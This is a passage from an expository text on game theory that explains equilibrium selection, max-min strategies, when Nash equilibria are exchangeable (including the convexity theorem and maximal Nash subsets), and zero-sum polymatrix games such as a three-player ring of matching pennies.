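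Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, explain the argument with two players who each decide whether to invest. Investing pays θ if the other player also invests and θ − 1 otherwise, while not investing pays 0. If both players know θ and it is between 0 and 1, both investing and neither investing are equilibria. Now suppose θ could be any number, and each player sees only a signal equal to θ plus a small random error of their own.

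A player with a signal below 0 won't invest, because the expected payoff is negative even if the other player invests. A player whose signal is exactly 0 thinks the other player's signal is below 0 with probability 1/2. The other player therefore stays out at least half the time, and investing would lose at least 1/2 on average. Players with signals slightly above 0 therefore won't invest either, so neither will players with slightly higher signals, and so on. Similar reasoning starts from signals above 1, where investing is always better, and works downwards. The two chains meet at 1/2, where a player who thinks the other is equally likely to invest or not expects 0 either way. Players therefore invest if their signal is above 1/2, and investing is risk-dominant exactly when θ is above 1/2.

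The same method works for Nash's fifth example. Suppose the row player gets an extra θ for choosing b and the column player gets an extra θ for choosing β, so θ = 0 gives the original game. If θ is very high, b and β are the best choices whatever the other player does. If θ is very low, a and α are the best choices. Each player again sees θ with a small error, and chooses a or α if the value they see is below some cut-off and b or β if it is above.

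Let q be the probability that a row player whose signal is exactly at the cut-off gives to α, and let p be the probability that a column player in the same position gives to a. Then q is the probability that the column player's error exceeds the row player's by less than the gap between the two cut-offs, and p is the probability that it exceeds it by more. So p + q = 1. At the cut-offs, both players must also be indifferent, which requires

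8q = 3 + θ and 8p = 2 + θ.

When the errors are tiny, the two cut-offs are almost equal, so we can use the same θ in both. Adding the equations gives 8 = 5 + 2θ, so both cut-offs are close to 3/2. In Nash's game θ is 0, well below the cut-offs, so the players choose (a, α). The products of losses, (5 − θ)(6 − θ) and (3 + θ)(2 + θ), are also equal at θ = 3/2.

This result relies on values of θ at which one action is best whatever the other players do, even though the players may be almost certain that the true θ is not one of them. However small the errors are, the reasoning starts from those values and extends to others. The players must also know how the errors arise, know that the others know it, and so on. Morris and Shin add that, in some games with more actions, the form of the errors affects which equilibrium the players reach.

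### Rare mistakes

A population may also settle on one equilibrium by trial and error. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, studied people who repeatedly play a coordination game with different partners. They choose best replies to incomplete information about past play and occasionally make mistakes. If mistakes are very rare, then in the long run the population typically spends almost all its time at one equilibrium, which Young called *stochastically stable*. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, similarly found that continuing mistakes greatly reduce the number of equilibria that can last.

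Suppose Nash's fifth example is played by two large populations of equal size, one for each position, whose members revise their choices at different times. If everyone is playing (b, β) and slightly more than a quarter of the row players choose a by mistake, α becomes the better choice for the column players. Enough of them may then switch to α to make a the better choice for the row players too. To upset (a, α), more than 5/8 of the column players would have to choose β by mistake, or more than 3/4 of the row players would have to choose b. As mistakes become rarer, upsetting (a, α) becomes far less likely than upsetting (b, β), so the populations spend almost all their time at (a, α). In games with two actions for each player, the equilibrium that takes more mistakes to upset is the risk-dominant one.

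But the result depends on how often people make mistakes in different situations. *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) considers a game in which both players get 8 if they choose action 1 and 6 if they choose action 2. If their choices differ, the player who chose action 1 gets 0 and the other gets 4. With 100 people who all play each other, 40 simultaneous mistakes can move the population from action 1 to action 2, but it takes 61 to move it back. If mistakes are equally likely in every situation, the population therefore ends up with action 2, even though everyone would get more if they all chose action 1.

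Bergin and Lipman question whether people would experiment as often when everyone is already earning the highest payoff in the game. Suppose the chance of a mistake is ε when most people choose action 2, but only ε² when most choose action 1. Then 40 mistakes away from action 1 are about as unlikely as 80 mistakes at rate ε, so the population spends most of its time at action 1. More generally, they proved that suitable mistake rates can produce any long-run pattern that could persist without mistakes. The original prediction survives if the rates differ only by fixed multiples, such as one always being twice the other.

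The long run can also be very long. If each of the 100 people errs with probability 1/100, the chance that 40 of them err in the same period is less than 1 in 10⁵⁰. In practice, such a population would stay at whichever equilibrium it reached first.

### When players may use different rules

A rule for choosing an equilibrium helps only if the players can expect each other to use it. Suppose that in Nash's fifth example, the row player chooses the risk-dominant equilibrium and the column player chooses the row player's favourite. They play a and β and get −1 and −4, although either rule would have led to an equilibrium if both players had used it. Choosing between these two rules is a game with the same payoff table as the original, and a rule for choosing between rules would raise the same problem again.

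Well-motivated rules can select different equilibria, so players who follow different rules may fail to coordinate. Van Damme describes a stag hunt in which a safe action always yields x, while a risky action yields 1 if everyone chooses it and nothing otherwise. With three players, Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance selects the risky action if (1 − x)² > x, which holds when x is below about 0.38. The method of global games, which introduces slight uncertainty about the payoffs, selects it only when x is below 1/3. At x = 0.35, two players who follow risk dominance would take the risky action and get nothing if the third follows the global games method.

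Harsanyi and Selten could reply that a rational player follows the correct theory of rationality and knows that other rational players do the same. That would solve the problem if everyone accepted the theory, but it doesn't show why they should. A 1996 result by Henk Norde and colleagues, which van Damme reports, makes that harder to show. If some players are committed to their part of a game's solution, it seems reasonable that the rest of the solution should solve the game that remains for the others. Norde and colleagues proved that a theory must accept every Nash equilibrium if it meets this requirement, gives every game a solution, and has a lone player choose the best available actions.

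Global games and models of learning with rare mistakes don't require the players to adopt a rule for selecting equilibria. But global games require shared knowledge about the uncertainty, and learning requires experience, so neither helps two strangers who are sure of the payoffs and play once. Such players may have to rely on something outside the payoff table, such as a focal point or a shared signal.

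Not knowing which rule the other player will follow can be a reason to choose the risk-dominant equilibrium. In Nash's fifth example, a row player who thinks α and β are equally likely has a higher expected payoff from a, and a column player who thinks a and b are equally likely has a higher expected payoff from α. If both hold these beliefs, they reach (a, α) without agreeing on a rule.

The same approach fails in the battle of the sexes. If each thinks the other is equally likely to choose either event, the man goes to the fight and the woman to the ballet. Risk dominance doesn't help either, because the product of losses is 6 at both pure equilibria. Since Harsanyi and Selten's theory must treat the players symmetrically, it selects the mixed equilibrium, in which each player's expected payoff is 1/5. Each would get 1 even by going together to the other's favourite event.

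### Playing for security

Players who can't predict each other might instead use their max-min strategies. In Nash's fifth example, a row player who chooses a with probability x expects 5x − 4 against α and 2 − 3x against β. The lower of these is highest at x = 3/4, where both equal −1/4. Similarly, the column player's max-min strategy is to choose α with probability 5/8, which also guarantees an expected payoff of −1/4.

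The mixed equilibrium also gives each player an expected payoff of −1/4, but neither player is guaranteed that amount. The row player's equilibrium mixture yields an expected −11/4 if the column player chooses α, and the column player's yields −7/4 if the row player chooses a. So a player who expects no more than the mixed equilibrium payoff could guarantee the same amount with the max-min strategy.

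Harsanyi called a game "unprofitable" if its equilibria pay the players only what they could guarantee themselves. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) quotes Aumann's remark that in such games it is "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies". Nash's fifth example isn't unprofitable, because both pure equilibria pay each player more than the −1/4 they can guarantee themselves. But its mixed equilibrium pays only −1/4, so Aumann's remark is a good argument against it.

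The two max-min strategies don't form an equilibrium. If the column player chooses α with probability 5/8, the row player can expect 1/4 by always choosing a. If the row player chooses a with probability 3/4, the column player can expect 5/4 by always choosing α. So each player has a reason to abandon their max-min strategy if they expect the other to use theirs, and if both switch, they reach (a, α).

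Hargreaves Heap and Seven ask whether people who see the world as zero-sum harm themselves if they use max-min strategies everywhere. One advantage of these strategies is that their guarantees hold even when players choose separately. Combining strategies from different equilibria can leave both players with less than they could guarantee. In one of their examples, the two equilibria have payoffs of (4, 2) and (3, 5), but both players get 0 if they combine strategies from different equilibria. If all four combinations are equally likely, each player's expected payoff is 1.75, less than the 2 that either could guarantee. In Nash's fifth example, players who choose at random between their pure equilibrium strategies have an expected payoff of −1/2 each, which is also less than they could guarantee.

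Max-min strategies can give both players better outcomes than an equilibrium does. In the following example from Hargreaves Heap and Seven, players may use only pure strategies, and higher numbers mean better outcomes.

| | z | y | x |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 6, 6 | 4, 3 | 8, 7 |
| y | 3, 4 | 5, 5 | 9, 2 |
| x | 7, 8 | 2, 9 | 1, 1 |

The only equilibrium is (y, y), where both players get 5. The worst outcome from z is 4, compared with 3 from y and 1 from x, so two players who follow the max-min rule, choosing the action with the best worst outcome, both choose z and get 6. This isn't an equilibrium because either player would do better by switching to x. Hargreaves Heap and Seven proved that, with mixed strategies allowed, max-min play can leave both players better off than every equilibrium only if at least one of them has three or more actions. That rules it out in Nash's fifth example,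 where each player has two.

How much players lose by playing for security also depends on features of the payoffs that don't affect the equilibria. In the version of Nash's example with bonuses of 3 and 4, the max-min strategies are a and α, which guarantee the row player 1 and the column player 2. Players who seek security would therefore reach the equilibrium that risk dominance selects. If the row player instead got a bonus of 6 whenever the column player chose α, and the column player got a bonus of 5 whenever the row player chose a, the max-min strategies would be b and β. Hargreaves Heap and Seven proved that, for any equilibrium of a two-player game, one can add bonuses of this kind so that the equilibrium pays the same as before and every max-min strategy guarantees its player at least that amount.

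## Two-player games in general: exchangeable exactly when the equilibrium set is convex

In Nash's fifth example, the players disagree about which equilibrium is best. But strategies from different equilibria can fail to form an equilibrium together even when every equilibrium gives both players the highest payoff in the game. This happens in the game from earlier sections in which both players get 1 unless the row player chooses b and the column player chooses β.

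| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| b | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

### An L-shaped set of equilibria

Let p be the probability that the row player chooses b, and q the probability that the column player chooses β. Each player's expected payoff is 1 − pq. If q is above 0, the row player's best choice is p = 0, and if q is 0, every choice of p is equally good. The same is true for the column player with p and q swapped, so a profile is an equilibrium exactly when p = 0 or q = 0. On a graph with p on the horizontal axis and q on the vertical axis, the equilibria form an L, made of two line segments that meet at (a, α).

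Recombining the equilibria (b, α) and (a, β) can give (b, β), where both players get 0. Payoff dominance can't help them choose, since all the equilibria give the same payoffs.

The L is not convex. At the midpoint between the equilibria (b, α) and (a, β), each player chooses either strategy with probability 1/2 and has an expected payoff of 3/4. The first player could raise this to 1 by choosing a for certain, and the second by choosing α for certain, so the midpoint is not an equilibrium.

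In this game, the players can avoid the problem by dropping weakly dominated strategies. A strategy is *weakly dominated* if another strategy of the same player never does worse and sometimes does better. Here a weakly dominates b and every mixture that includes b, and α weakly dominates β and every mixture that includes β, so only (a, α) is left. In the sixth example in Nash's article, both players get 1 at (a, α) and 0 everywhere else, so (b, β), which Nash called "an example of instability", is also an equilibrium. Dropping weakly dominated strategies likewise removes it. This method doesn't help in the battle of the sexes, where neither player has a weakly dominated strategy.

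The order of reasoning also matters. Suppose the row player in the L-shaped game starts by ruling out β, because a sensible column player would avoid it. Then b is just as good as a, so the row player has no reason to drop it. If the column player rules out b first, β likewise becomes as good as α. The two may then play b and β. To be safe, each player has to drop their own dominated strategies before predicting what the other will do.

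### The convexity theorem

Chin, Parthasarathy and Raghavan (1974), in *Structure of equilibria in N-person non-cooperative games*, showed that the equilibria of a two-player game are exchangeable exactly when they form a convex set. One direction follows from Nash's Theorems 3 and 4, which show that exchangeable equilibria form a convex set in games with any number of players. To prove the converse, let (x, y) and (x′, y′) be two equilibria. Let x̂ be the strategy that plays x with probability λ and x′ with probability 1 − λ, and let ŷ mix y and y′ in the same proportion. Then (x̂, ŷ) is a weighted average of the two equilibria.

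Suppose that every such average is an equilibrium. Since x̂ is a best reply to ŷ, both of the strategies it mixes must be best replies to ŷ, so x and x′ earn the same against it. With f for the row player's expected payoff, let

D = f(x, y) − f(x′, y) and D′ = f(x, y′) − f(x′, y′).

These are the advantages of x over x′ against y and against y′. The advantage against ŷ is their weighted average, so

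λD + (1 − λ)D′ = 0 for every λ between 0 and 1.

This is possible only if D and D′ are both zero. So x′ gives the row player the same payoff against y as x does, and since x is a best reply to y, x′ is too. Similarly, x is a best reply to y′. The same argument for the column player shows that y and y′ are both best replies to x and to x′, so (x, y′) and (x′, y) are equilibria.

The proof needs only two values of λ, such as 1/3 and 2/3, but one value is not enough. In Nash's third example, where the players get 1 for matching and −10 otherwise, the coin-toss equilibrium is the equal-parts average of (a, α) and (b, β). The advantage of a over b is 11 against α and −11 against β, and these cancel only at λ = 1/2. So one average of these two equilibria is an equilibrium, even though the two are not exchangeable.

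### What changes with a third player

With two players, the row player's only opponent uses y, y′ or a mixture of them, and payoffs vary linearly along the line between y and y′. If a third player uses z in one equilibrium and z′ in the other, the row player can also face combinations that are not on the line between (y, z) and (y′, z′). Suppose each opponent independently plays the first equilibrium's strategy with probability λ and the second's otherwise. The row player then faces (y, z) with probability λ², (y′, z′) with probability (1 − λ)², and each of the mismatched pairs (y, z′) and (y′, z) with probability λ(1 − λ).

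Let A, B, C and D be the advantages of x over x′ against (y, z), (y, z′), (y′, z) and (y′, z′). If every average is an equilibrium, then

λ²A + λ(1 − λ)(B + C) + (1 − λ)²D = 0

for every λ between 0 and 1. It follows that A = 0, D = 0 and B + C = 0, but B and C need not be zero themselves. The row player may prefer x against (y, z′) exactly as strongly as x′ against (y′, z). Every average gives these two pairs equal weight, so the preferences cancel out, but in a recombined profile the row player may face just one of them. Chin and colleagues constructed a three-player game in which this happens, so its equilibria form a convex set without being exchangeable.

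If every equilibrium of a two-player game uses every action, the game has only one equilibrium. Suppose there were two. All of a player's actions would be best replies in both, so the equilibria would be exchangeable and every average of them would be an equilibrium. Now extend the line through the two equilibria beyond one end. Because payoffs are linear, all of a player's actions would remain equally good along the extension, so each point would be an equilibrium up to and including the first where some action's probability is zero. That last equilibrium wouldn't use every action, which contradicts the assumption.

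Chin and colleagues found a three-player game with exactly two equilibria, both of which use every action. Player 1 has three actions and the others have two each. If players 2 and 3 choose their first actions with probabilities q and r, player 1 is indifferent only if q = r and 6r² − 5r + 1 = 0. This quadratic equation has two solutions, 1/2 and 1/3, whereas a linear equation has at most one unless it is always true. The two equilibria are not exchangeable, because player 1 would no longer be indifferent if player 2 used 1/2 and player 3 used 1/3.

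### Dividing the equilibria into exchangeable sets

When the equilibria of a two-player game are not all exchangeable, players can still identify sets of equilibria that are. The largest such sets are the maximal Nash subsets, which Nash called sub-solutions. Millham extended some results about the structure of zero-sum games to a wider class of two-player games in *On nash subsets of bimatrix games* (1974). Jansen proved in *Maximal nash subsets for bimatrix games* (1981) that the equilibrium set of every two-player game is the union of finitely many maximal Nash subsets.

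Von Stengel explains the structure by labeling each strategy with the actions that its player leaves unused and the opponent's actions that are best replies to it. The labels in the L-shaped game are as follows.

| Strategy | Labels |
|---|---|
| a | b, α, β |
| b | a, α |
| Any mixture of a and b | α |
| α | a, b, β |
| β | a, α |
| Any mixture of α and β | a |

Two strategies form an equilibrium exactly when their lists together include every action of both players. If an action is missing from both lists, its player is using it even though it isn't a best reply. The lists for a and β include all four actions, so (a, β) is an equilibrium. The lists for b and β include only a and α, so (b, β) is not.

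Take any two lists of labels that together include every action. Every row strategy that has at least the labels on the first list forms an equilibrium with every column strategy that has at least the labels on the second, so these equilibria form an exchangeable set. Every equilibrium belongs to at least one such set, and there are only finitely many possible lists, so finitely many exchangeable sets cover all the equilibria. In the L-shaped game, the lists {b, α, β} and {a} give the segment in which the row player chooses a, and {α} and {a, b, β} give the segment in which the column player chooses α.

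A program can compute the maximal Nash subsets by first finding the *extreme equilibria*, which are the corners of these sets. It then links each row strategy to each column strategy with which it forms an extreme equilibrium, and looks for the largest groups in which every row strategy is linked to every column strategy. In the L-shaped game, the extreme equilibria are (a, α), (a, β) and (b, α), so one group is a with α and β, and the other is a and b with α. Mixing freely within a group gives a maximal Nash subset.

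In the pennies game with the option of sitting out, each player has two corner strategies, sitting out and tossing a fair coin. All four pairs are equilibria, so there is a single group, and all the game's equilibria are exchangeable.

Von Stengel and three colleagues published an algorithm for these steps in 2010. The online program *Solve a Bimatrix Game* accepts games with up to 15 actions per player. The limit is low because the number of corners to check typically grows exponentially with the size of the game. Gambit, a collection of game theory software, also finds the extreme equilibria and can group them into convex sets. Its documentation includes a game with two extreme equilibria, in which the first player has three actions and the second has two. The first player always uses their first action in both equilibria, while the second player uses their own first action always in one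 and half the time in the other. Both equilibria belong to one convex set, so the second player can use that action with any probability from 1/2 to 1 in equilibrium.

Some games have many maximal Nash subsets. A matching game like Nash's third example, but with n actions, has an equilibrium for every non-empty set of actions, in which both players choose among those actions with equal probability. This gives 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria, no two of which are exchangeable. In 1997, Thomas Quint and Martin Shubik conjectured that no nondegenerate game with n actions for each player has more equilibria than this. Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel (2024), in *A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*, proved the conjecture for n = 5, the last open case, where the maximum is 31. The conjecture is also true for smaller n but false for larger n.

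A strategy that belongs to every maximal Nash subset forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other player. A player who chooses it doesn't need to know which equilibrium strategy the other will play to reach an equilibrium. In the L-shaped game, a belongs to both subsets, but b belongs to only one and forms an equilibrium only with α. A game can have a strategy like a even if its equilibria are not exchangeable, though the battle of the sexes has none.

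Because D and D′ are zero in the convexity proof, switching between exchangeable strategies never changes a player's own payoff. Within a maximal Nash subset, the row player's payoff therefore depends only on the column player's strategy, and vice versa. Each payoff ranges over an interval independently of the other, so the possible payoff pairs form a rectangle, which may be just a line segment or a point. In Nash's fourth example, where neither player can affect their own payoff, the rectangle is a square with both payoffs ranging from 0 to 1. Lehrer, Solan and Viossat, in *Equilibrium payoffs of finite games*, proved that the possible sets of equilibrium payoffs in two-player games are exactly the finite unions of such rectangles.

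### Games with complementary actions

Some equilibria are exchangeable because of how the players' actions are ordered. Suppose two neighbouring shops each close at 5, 6 or 9 o'clock. A shop that closes at 5 or 6 earns 1 whatever the other does. A shop that stays open until 9 earns 2 if the other does too and 0 otherwise, because one open shop attracts few evening customers. The pure equilibria are (9, 9) and the four profiles in which both shops close at 5 or 6.

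This is a game of *strategic complementarities*, in which a player's best reply rises or stays the same when others choose higher actions. As *Strategic complementarity in games* (2024) explains, economists study these games using the order of the actions instead of convexity. In *The equilibrium set of two-player games with complementarities is a sublattice*, Echenique (2003) considered two-player games of this kind in which each player can rank all their own actions from lowest to highest. He proved that, given any two pure equilibria, combining each player's higher action also gives a pure equilibrium, as does combining each player's lower action.

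If one equilibrium has the higher strategy for both players, the two new profiles are just the original equilibria, so the theorem doesn't establish whether recombining them gives equilibria. If each equilibrium has the higher strategy for a different player, the new profiles are the recombined ones. For example, recombining the shops' equilibria (5, 6) and (6, 5) gives the equilibria (5, 5) and (6, 6). But (9, 9) is higher than (5, 6) for both shops, and recombining those two can give (5, 9), where the second shop earns nothing.

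The proof is short if complementarity means that the advantage of a higher action over a lower one never falls when the other player's action rises. Suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) are equilibria, with x′ higher than x but y′ lower than y. Then

f(x′, y) − f(x, y) ≥ f(x′, y′) − f(x, y′).

The left side can't be positive, because x is a best reply to y, and the right side can't be negative, because x′ is a best reply to y′. Both must therefore be zero, so x and x′ are best replies to both y and y′. The same argument applies to the column player, so the equilibria are exchangeable.

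The L-shaped game also has complementary actions if we rank a above b and β above α. Both players' actions are then higher in the equilibrium (a, β) than in (b, α), so Echenique's theorem doesn't imply that the two equilibria are exchangeable, and they are not.

With more players, the theorem can fail for a reason that yyasuda (2014) discusses in *Echenique (2003)*. If a player has only one opponent, and that opponent's actions are completely ranked, then one of any two actions is higher. With two opponents, one may choose a higher action while the other chooses a lower one, and complementarity does not determine how the third player should respond. The same problem arises if a single opponent chooses both a price and an advertising budget.

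Mixed strategies cause a similar problem because some of them can't be ranked. For example, closing at 6 for certain is neither higher nor lower than tossing a coin to choose between 5 and 9. *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices* (Che, Kim and Kojima, 2026) develops a theory that places weaker requirements on the ordering, and uses it to study how mixed equilibria shift when a game's conditions change.

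### Comparing total payoffs

Exchangeability in zero-sum games and in games with complementary actions can be derived in the same way, according to *A Lattice-Theoretical Optimization Approach to Nash Equilibria in Two-Person Games*. The approach is to find a function that reaches its best value exactly at the equilibria. One such function is the Nash gap, the total that the two players could gain by switching separately. Let M(y) be the most that the row player can get against y, N(x) the most that the column player can get against x, and W(x, y) the sum of the players' payoffs. Then the total gain is

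G(x, y) = M(y) + N(x) − W(x, y).

It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when (x, y) is an equilibrium. If we recombine the equilibria (x, y) and (x′, y′) in both possible ways and add the gains, the terms M and N cancel against those of the original equilibria, which leaves

G(x, y′) + G(x′, y) = [W(x, y) + W(x′, y′)] − [W(x, y′) + W(x′, y)].

Two equilibria of any two-player game are therefore exchangeable exactly when the payoffs in the two recombined profiles add up to as much as those in the two equilibria. In a zero-sum game, both sums are zero. When actions are complementary and each player takes their higher action in a different equilibrium, the sum for the recombined profiles is at least as high as the sum for the equilibria. It can't be higher, because G is never negative, so the two sums are equal.

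In the battle of the sexes, the payoffs in the two pure equilibria add up to 6, and those in the two recombined profiles to −4. Each player could gain 2 by switching alone when both insist on their favourite, and 3 when both give in. These gains add up to 10, which is the difference between the two totals.

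## Matching pennies in a ring of three: a zero-sum game that is not exchangeable

Any two-player game can be turned into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a bystander who has only one action and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs. In the battle of the sexes, the bystander gets −3 if the man and the woman go out together and 2 if they go to different events. The couple's choices and payoffs are the same as before, so the equilibria are too, and they are still not exchangeable. If the man goes to the fight, as in one equilibrium, and the woman goes to the ballet, as in another, the result is not an equilibrium.

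Because this works for every two-player game, zero-sum payoffs alone don't make equilibria exchangeable or easy to compute once there are three players. Cai, Candogan and colleagues note in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* that finding an equilibrium is hard in general two-player games, and therefore in three-player zero-sum games. They study a narrower class of zero-sum games, in which players interact only in pairs. Equilibria in this class are easy to compute but still need not be exchangeable.

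### Three players in a ring

Ann, Ben and Cara each choose heads or tails, and each pair plays matching pennies for a stake of 1. Each player must use the same choice against both opponents. Ann wants to match Ben and differ from Cara, Ben wants to match Cara and differ from Ann, and Cara wants to match Ann and differ from Ben. The payoffs depend only on who, if anyone, differs from the other two.

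| Odd one out | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Ben | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cara | 2 | −2 | 0 |

If all three choose heads, a player who switches to tails still gets 0. Nobody can gain, so this is an equilibrium, and so is the profile in which all three choose tails. If Ann takes tails from the second equilibrium while Ben and Cara take heads from the first, Cara loses to both opponents and gets −2. She could get 2 by switching to tails, so the recombined profile is not an equilibrium.

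If Cara switches, Ben becomes the odd one out and Ann gets −2, so Ann wants to switch to heads. Then Ben wants to switch, then Cara again, and so on without end. The odd one out could restore agreement at any point by switching, but has no reason to because the payoff is 0 either way.

To find all the equilibria, let p, q and r be the probabilities with which Ann, Ben and Cara choose heads. Ann's advantage from heads over tails is 4(q − r), Ben's is 4(r − p) and Cara's is 4(p − q). Suppose q > r. Ann then chooses heads for certain, so p = 1. Since r < q, r is less than 1, and Ben's best reply is to choose tails for certain. But then q = 0, which can't be greater than r. If q < r, the same argument with heads and tails swapped also gives a contradiction. So q = r, and the same reasoning applied to Ben's advantage gives r = p.

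Conversely, if all three probabilities are equal, every player is indifferent between heads and tails. So the equilibria are exactly the profiles in which all three players choose heads with the same probability. On a graph with axes p, q and r, they form a diagonal of a cube.

Every strategy in this game is an equilibrium strategy, so a player told to choose an equilibrium strategy can still choose any strategy. If each player picks either heads or tails at random and sticks to it, the three agree only a quarter of the time. If each picks a probability of playing heads at random between 0 and 1, the chance that all three pick the same probability is zero.

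The set of equilibria is convex, which would be enough to make the equilibria exchangeable in a two-player game but is not enough here. Ann prefers heads by 4 if Ben chooses heads and Cara tails, and tails by 4 if Ben chooses tails and Cara heads. These two cases are equally likely in every equilibrium, so the opposite preferences cancel out, as they do in Chin and colleagues' three-player game.

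The players of the ring game can safely settle on an equilibrium by each tossing a fair coin. A player who does so expects 0 whatever the other two do, while any other strategy can lose on average. The fair coin is each player's only max-min strategy, and three fair coins form an equilibrium. A theory that ignores the names of the actions would also select fair coins. In Nash's third example that selection leads to the worst equilibrium, but here every equilibrium gives each player an expected payoff of 0, so the players lose nothing by following it.

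### Games made of pairs

The ring is a *polymatrix game*, in which some or all pairs of players play a two-player game with each other. Each player chooses one strategy for all of their two-player games, and their payoff is the sum of what they get in each. A polymatrix game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs add up to zero in every profile.

The payoffs within each pair need not add up to zero, or even to a constant. Cai and colleagues describe a game between several evaders, who each choose an exit, and several inspectors, who each watch one of the exits in their own area. If an inspector is watching an evader's exit, the inspector gets 1; otherwise the evader gets 1. All the players' payoffs add up to the number of evaders, and subtracting this number from one player's payoffs makes the game zero-sum without changing any best replies. But the payoffs between one evader and one inspector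 add up to 1 if the evader chooses an exit in that inspector's area, and to 0 otherwise.

We can describe the same game differently by giving every evader 1 at the start and letting an inspector who catches the evader take it away. If there are m inspectors, we count 1/m of the starting amount in each of the evader's m two-player games. Each pair's payoffs then add up to 1/m whatever the two players do, and nobody's total payoff changes. Cai and colleagues proved that every zero-sum polymatrix game has a description like this, in which each pair's payoffs have a constant sum. The ring game is therefore not special in being made of constant-sum two-player games, which in its case are three ordinary games of matching pennies.

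The battle of the sexes with a bystander is not a polymatrix game. If it were, the bystander's payoff would be the sum of two amounts, one depending only on the man's choice and the other only on the woman's. Each of the couple's actions appears once in the two outcomes where they go out together and once in the two where they are apart, so the bystander's payoffs would have the same total over each pair of outcomes. But the total is −6 for the outcomes where they are together and 4 for those where they are apart.

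Suppose one player in a three-player zero-sum polymatrix game has no real choice. That player's payoff is the sum of separate payoffs from the games with the other two, so the other two players' payoffs in each cell add up to a number for the row plus a number for the column. This makes the game between those two strategically zero-sum, in Moulin and Vial's sense, so its equilibria are exchangeable. Exchangeability can therefore fail in a three-player zero-sum polymatrix game only if all three players have a real choice.

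### One linear program for everybody

Cai and colleagues find the equilibria of a zero-sum polymatrix game with a single linear program. The unknowns are the mixed strategies of all the players, which together form a profile y, and one number wᵢ for each player i. With uᵢ(s, y) for what player i expects from action s when the others follow y, the program is:

minimise Σᵢ wᵢ, subject to wᵢ ≥ uᵢ(s, y) for every player i and every action s of player i.

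The probabilities in each strategy must also be at least zero and add up to 1.

The conditions ensure that wᵢ is at least the payoff from player i's best reply. Since the players' payoffs in y add up to zero, the sum of the wᵢ is at least the total they could gain by switching separately. This total is the Nash gap, which is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. An equilibrium exists by Nash's theorem, so the minimum of the sum is zero and the profiles that reach it are the equilibria. A second proof by Cai and colleagues uses the duality theorem of linear programming instead of Nash's theorem.

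The program is linear because the players interact in pairs. A player's expected payoff from an action is a sum with one term for each opponent, and each term is linear in that opponent's probabilities. In a general three-player game, the expected payoff can also contain products of two opponents' probabilities, which a linear program can't include.

In the ring game, Ann expects 2(q − r) from heads and 2(r − q) from tails, so her number must be at least the larger of the two, which is twice the distance between q and r. Adding the corresponding amounts for Ben and Cara gives a minimum of

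2|q − r| + 2|r − p| + 2|p − q| = 4 × (highest probability − lowest probability)

for any given p, q and r. This is zero exactly when the three probabilities are equal.

With two players, the program splits into the two separate problems described earlier, one per player. The ring program doesn't split, because each player's conditions compare the other two players' probabilities. If the three players solve it on separate computers, one may get the solution in which everyone chooses heads and another the solution in which everyone chooses tails. Both solutions are correct, but the players need to use the same one.

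### What carries over from two players

Computability and convexity carry over to zero-sum polymatrix games, since the solutions of a linear program form a convex set. Each player's set of equilibrium strategies is also convex. Exchangeability would require every combination of strategies from these sets to be an equilibrium, and in the ring game some combinations are not.

Another property that carries over concerns correlated equilibria, in which a device recommends an action to each player. Cai and colleagues proved that if the players in a zero-sum polymatrix game stop using the device and mix independently, each with the same overall probabilities as before, the result is always a Nash equilibrium. In the ring game, for example, the players might use a shared coin to decide whether they all play heads or all play tails. If each player flips a separate fair coin instead, the result is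 an equilibrium. In the battle of the sexes, replacing the shared coin with separate ones does not produce an equilibrium.

The proof uses the linear program. Let wᵢ be player i's average payoff with the device. If nobody can gain by ignoring the device, then wᵢ is at least player i's average payoff from always choosing any single action while the others follow their recommendations. That payoff is a sum over pairs, so it depends only on how often each opponent uses each action, not on correlation between the opponents. The conditions of the program therefore still hold when the players mix independently with the same frequencies. Because the game is zero-sum, the wᵢ add up to zero, so these mixed strategies and the wᵢ solve the program, and the strategies form an equilibrium.

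The same argument covers *coarse correlated equilibria*, which require only that no player can gain by deciding, before hearing a recommendation, to ignore the device. Many learning methods lead to such equilibria over time. If all the players of a zero-sum polymatrix game use learning methods whose average regret goes to zero, their average strategies approach the set of Nash equilibria.

Unique payoffs and guarantees do not carry over. Cai and colleagues show this with a chain of three players. Ann wants to match Ben, Ben wants to match Cara, and Ann and Cara don't play each other. Ann can only choose heads. In one equilibrium, Ben chooses tails and Cara chooses heads, which gives Ann −1, Ben 0 and Cara 1. In another, Ben tosses a fair coin and Cara chooses heads, which gives everyone an expected payoff of 0. Ben is indifferent because when Ann and Cara both choose heads, he wins one of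 his games and loses the other whatever he does. His choice still shifts payoff between Ann and Cara.

In every equilibrium of this chain, Cara always chooses heads. If she sometimes chose tails, Ben would always choose tails, and she would then do better with heads. But her max-min strategy is to flip a fair coin, which guarantees her an expected payoff of 0, while heads loses 1 if Ben also chooses heads. So her max-min strategy is not part of any equilibrium, and always choosing heads doesn't guarantee her equilibrium payoff.

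Yet the equilibria of the chain are exchangeable. They are the profiles in which Ann and Cara choose heads and Ben chooses heads with any probability up to 1/2, so any equilibrium strategy of Ben's fits with those of the others. In the ring game, by contrast, all equilibria give the same payoffs but are not exchangeable. In two-player zero-sum games, equilibria always have both properties, which follow from the value of the game.

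### When there is only one equilibrium

The equilibria of a game are trivially exchangeable if there is only one. *On the Uniqueness of Nash Equilibria in Multiagent Matrix Games* (Bailey, 2024) determines when a unique equilibrium is typical in polymatrix games in which each pair of players plays a zero-sum game. In the paper's basic model, a player's strategy is a list of numbers, each of which can be any size, and the length of the list is the player's dimension. Almost every such game has a unique equilibrium if the players' dimensions add up to an even number and no player has more than half of the total. If either condition fails, none of these games has a unique equilibrium.

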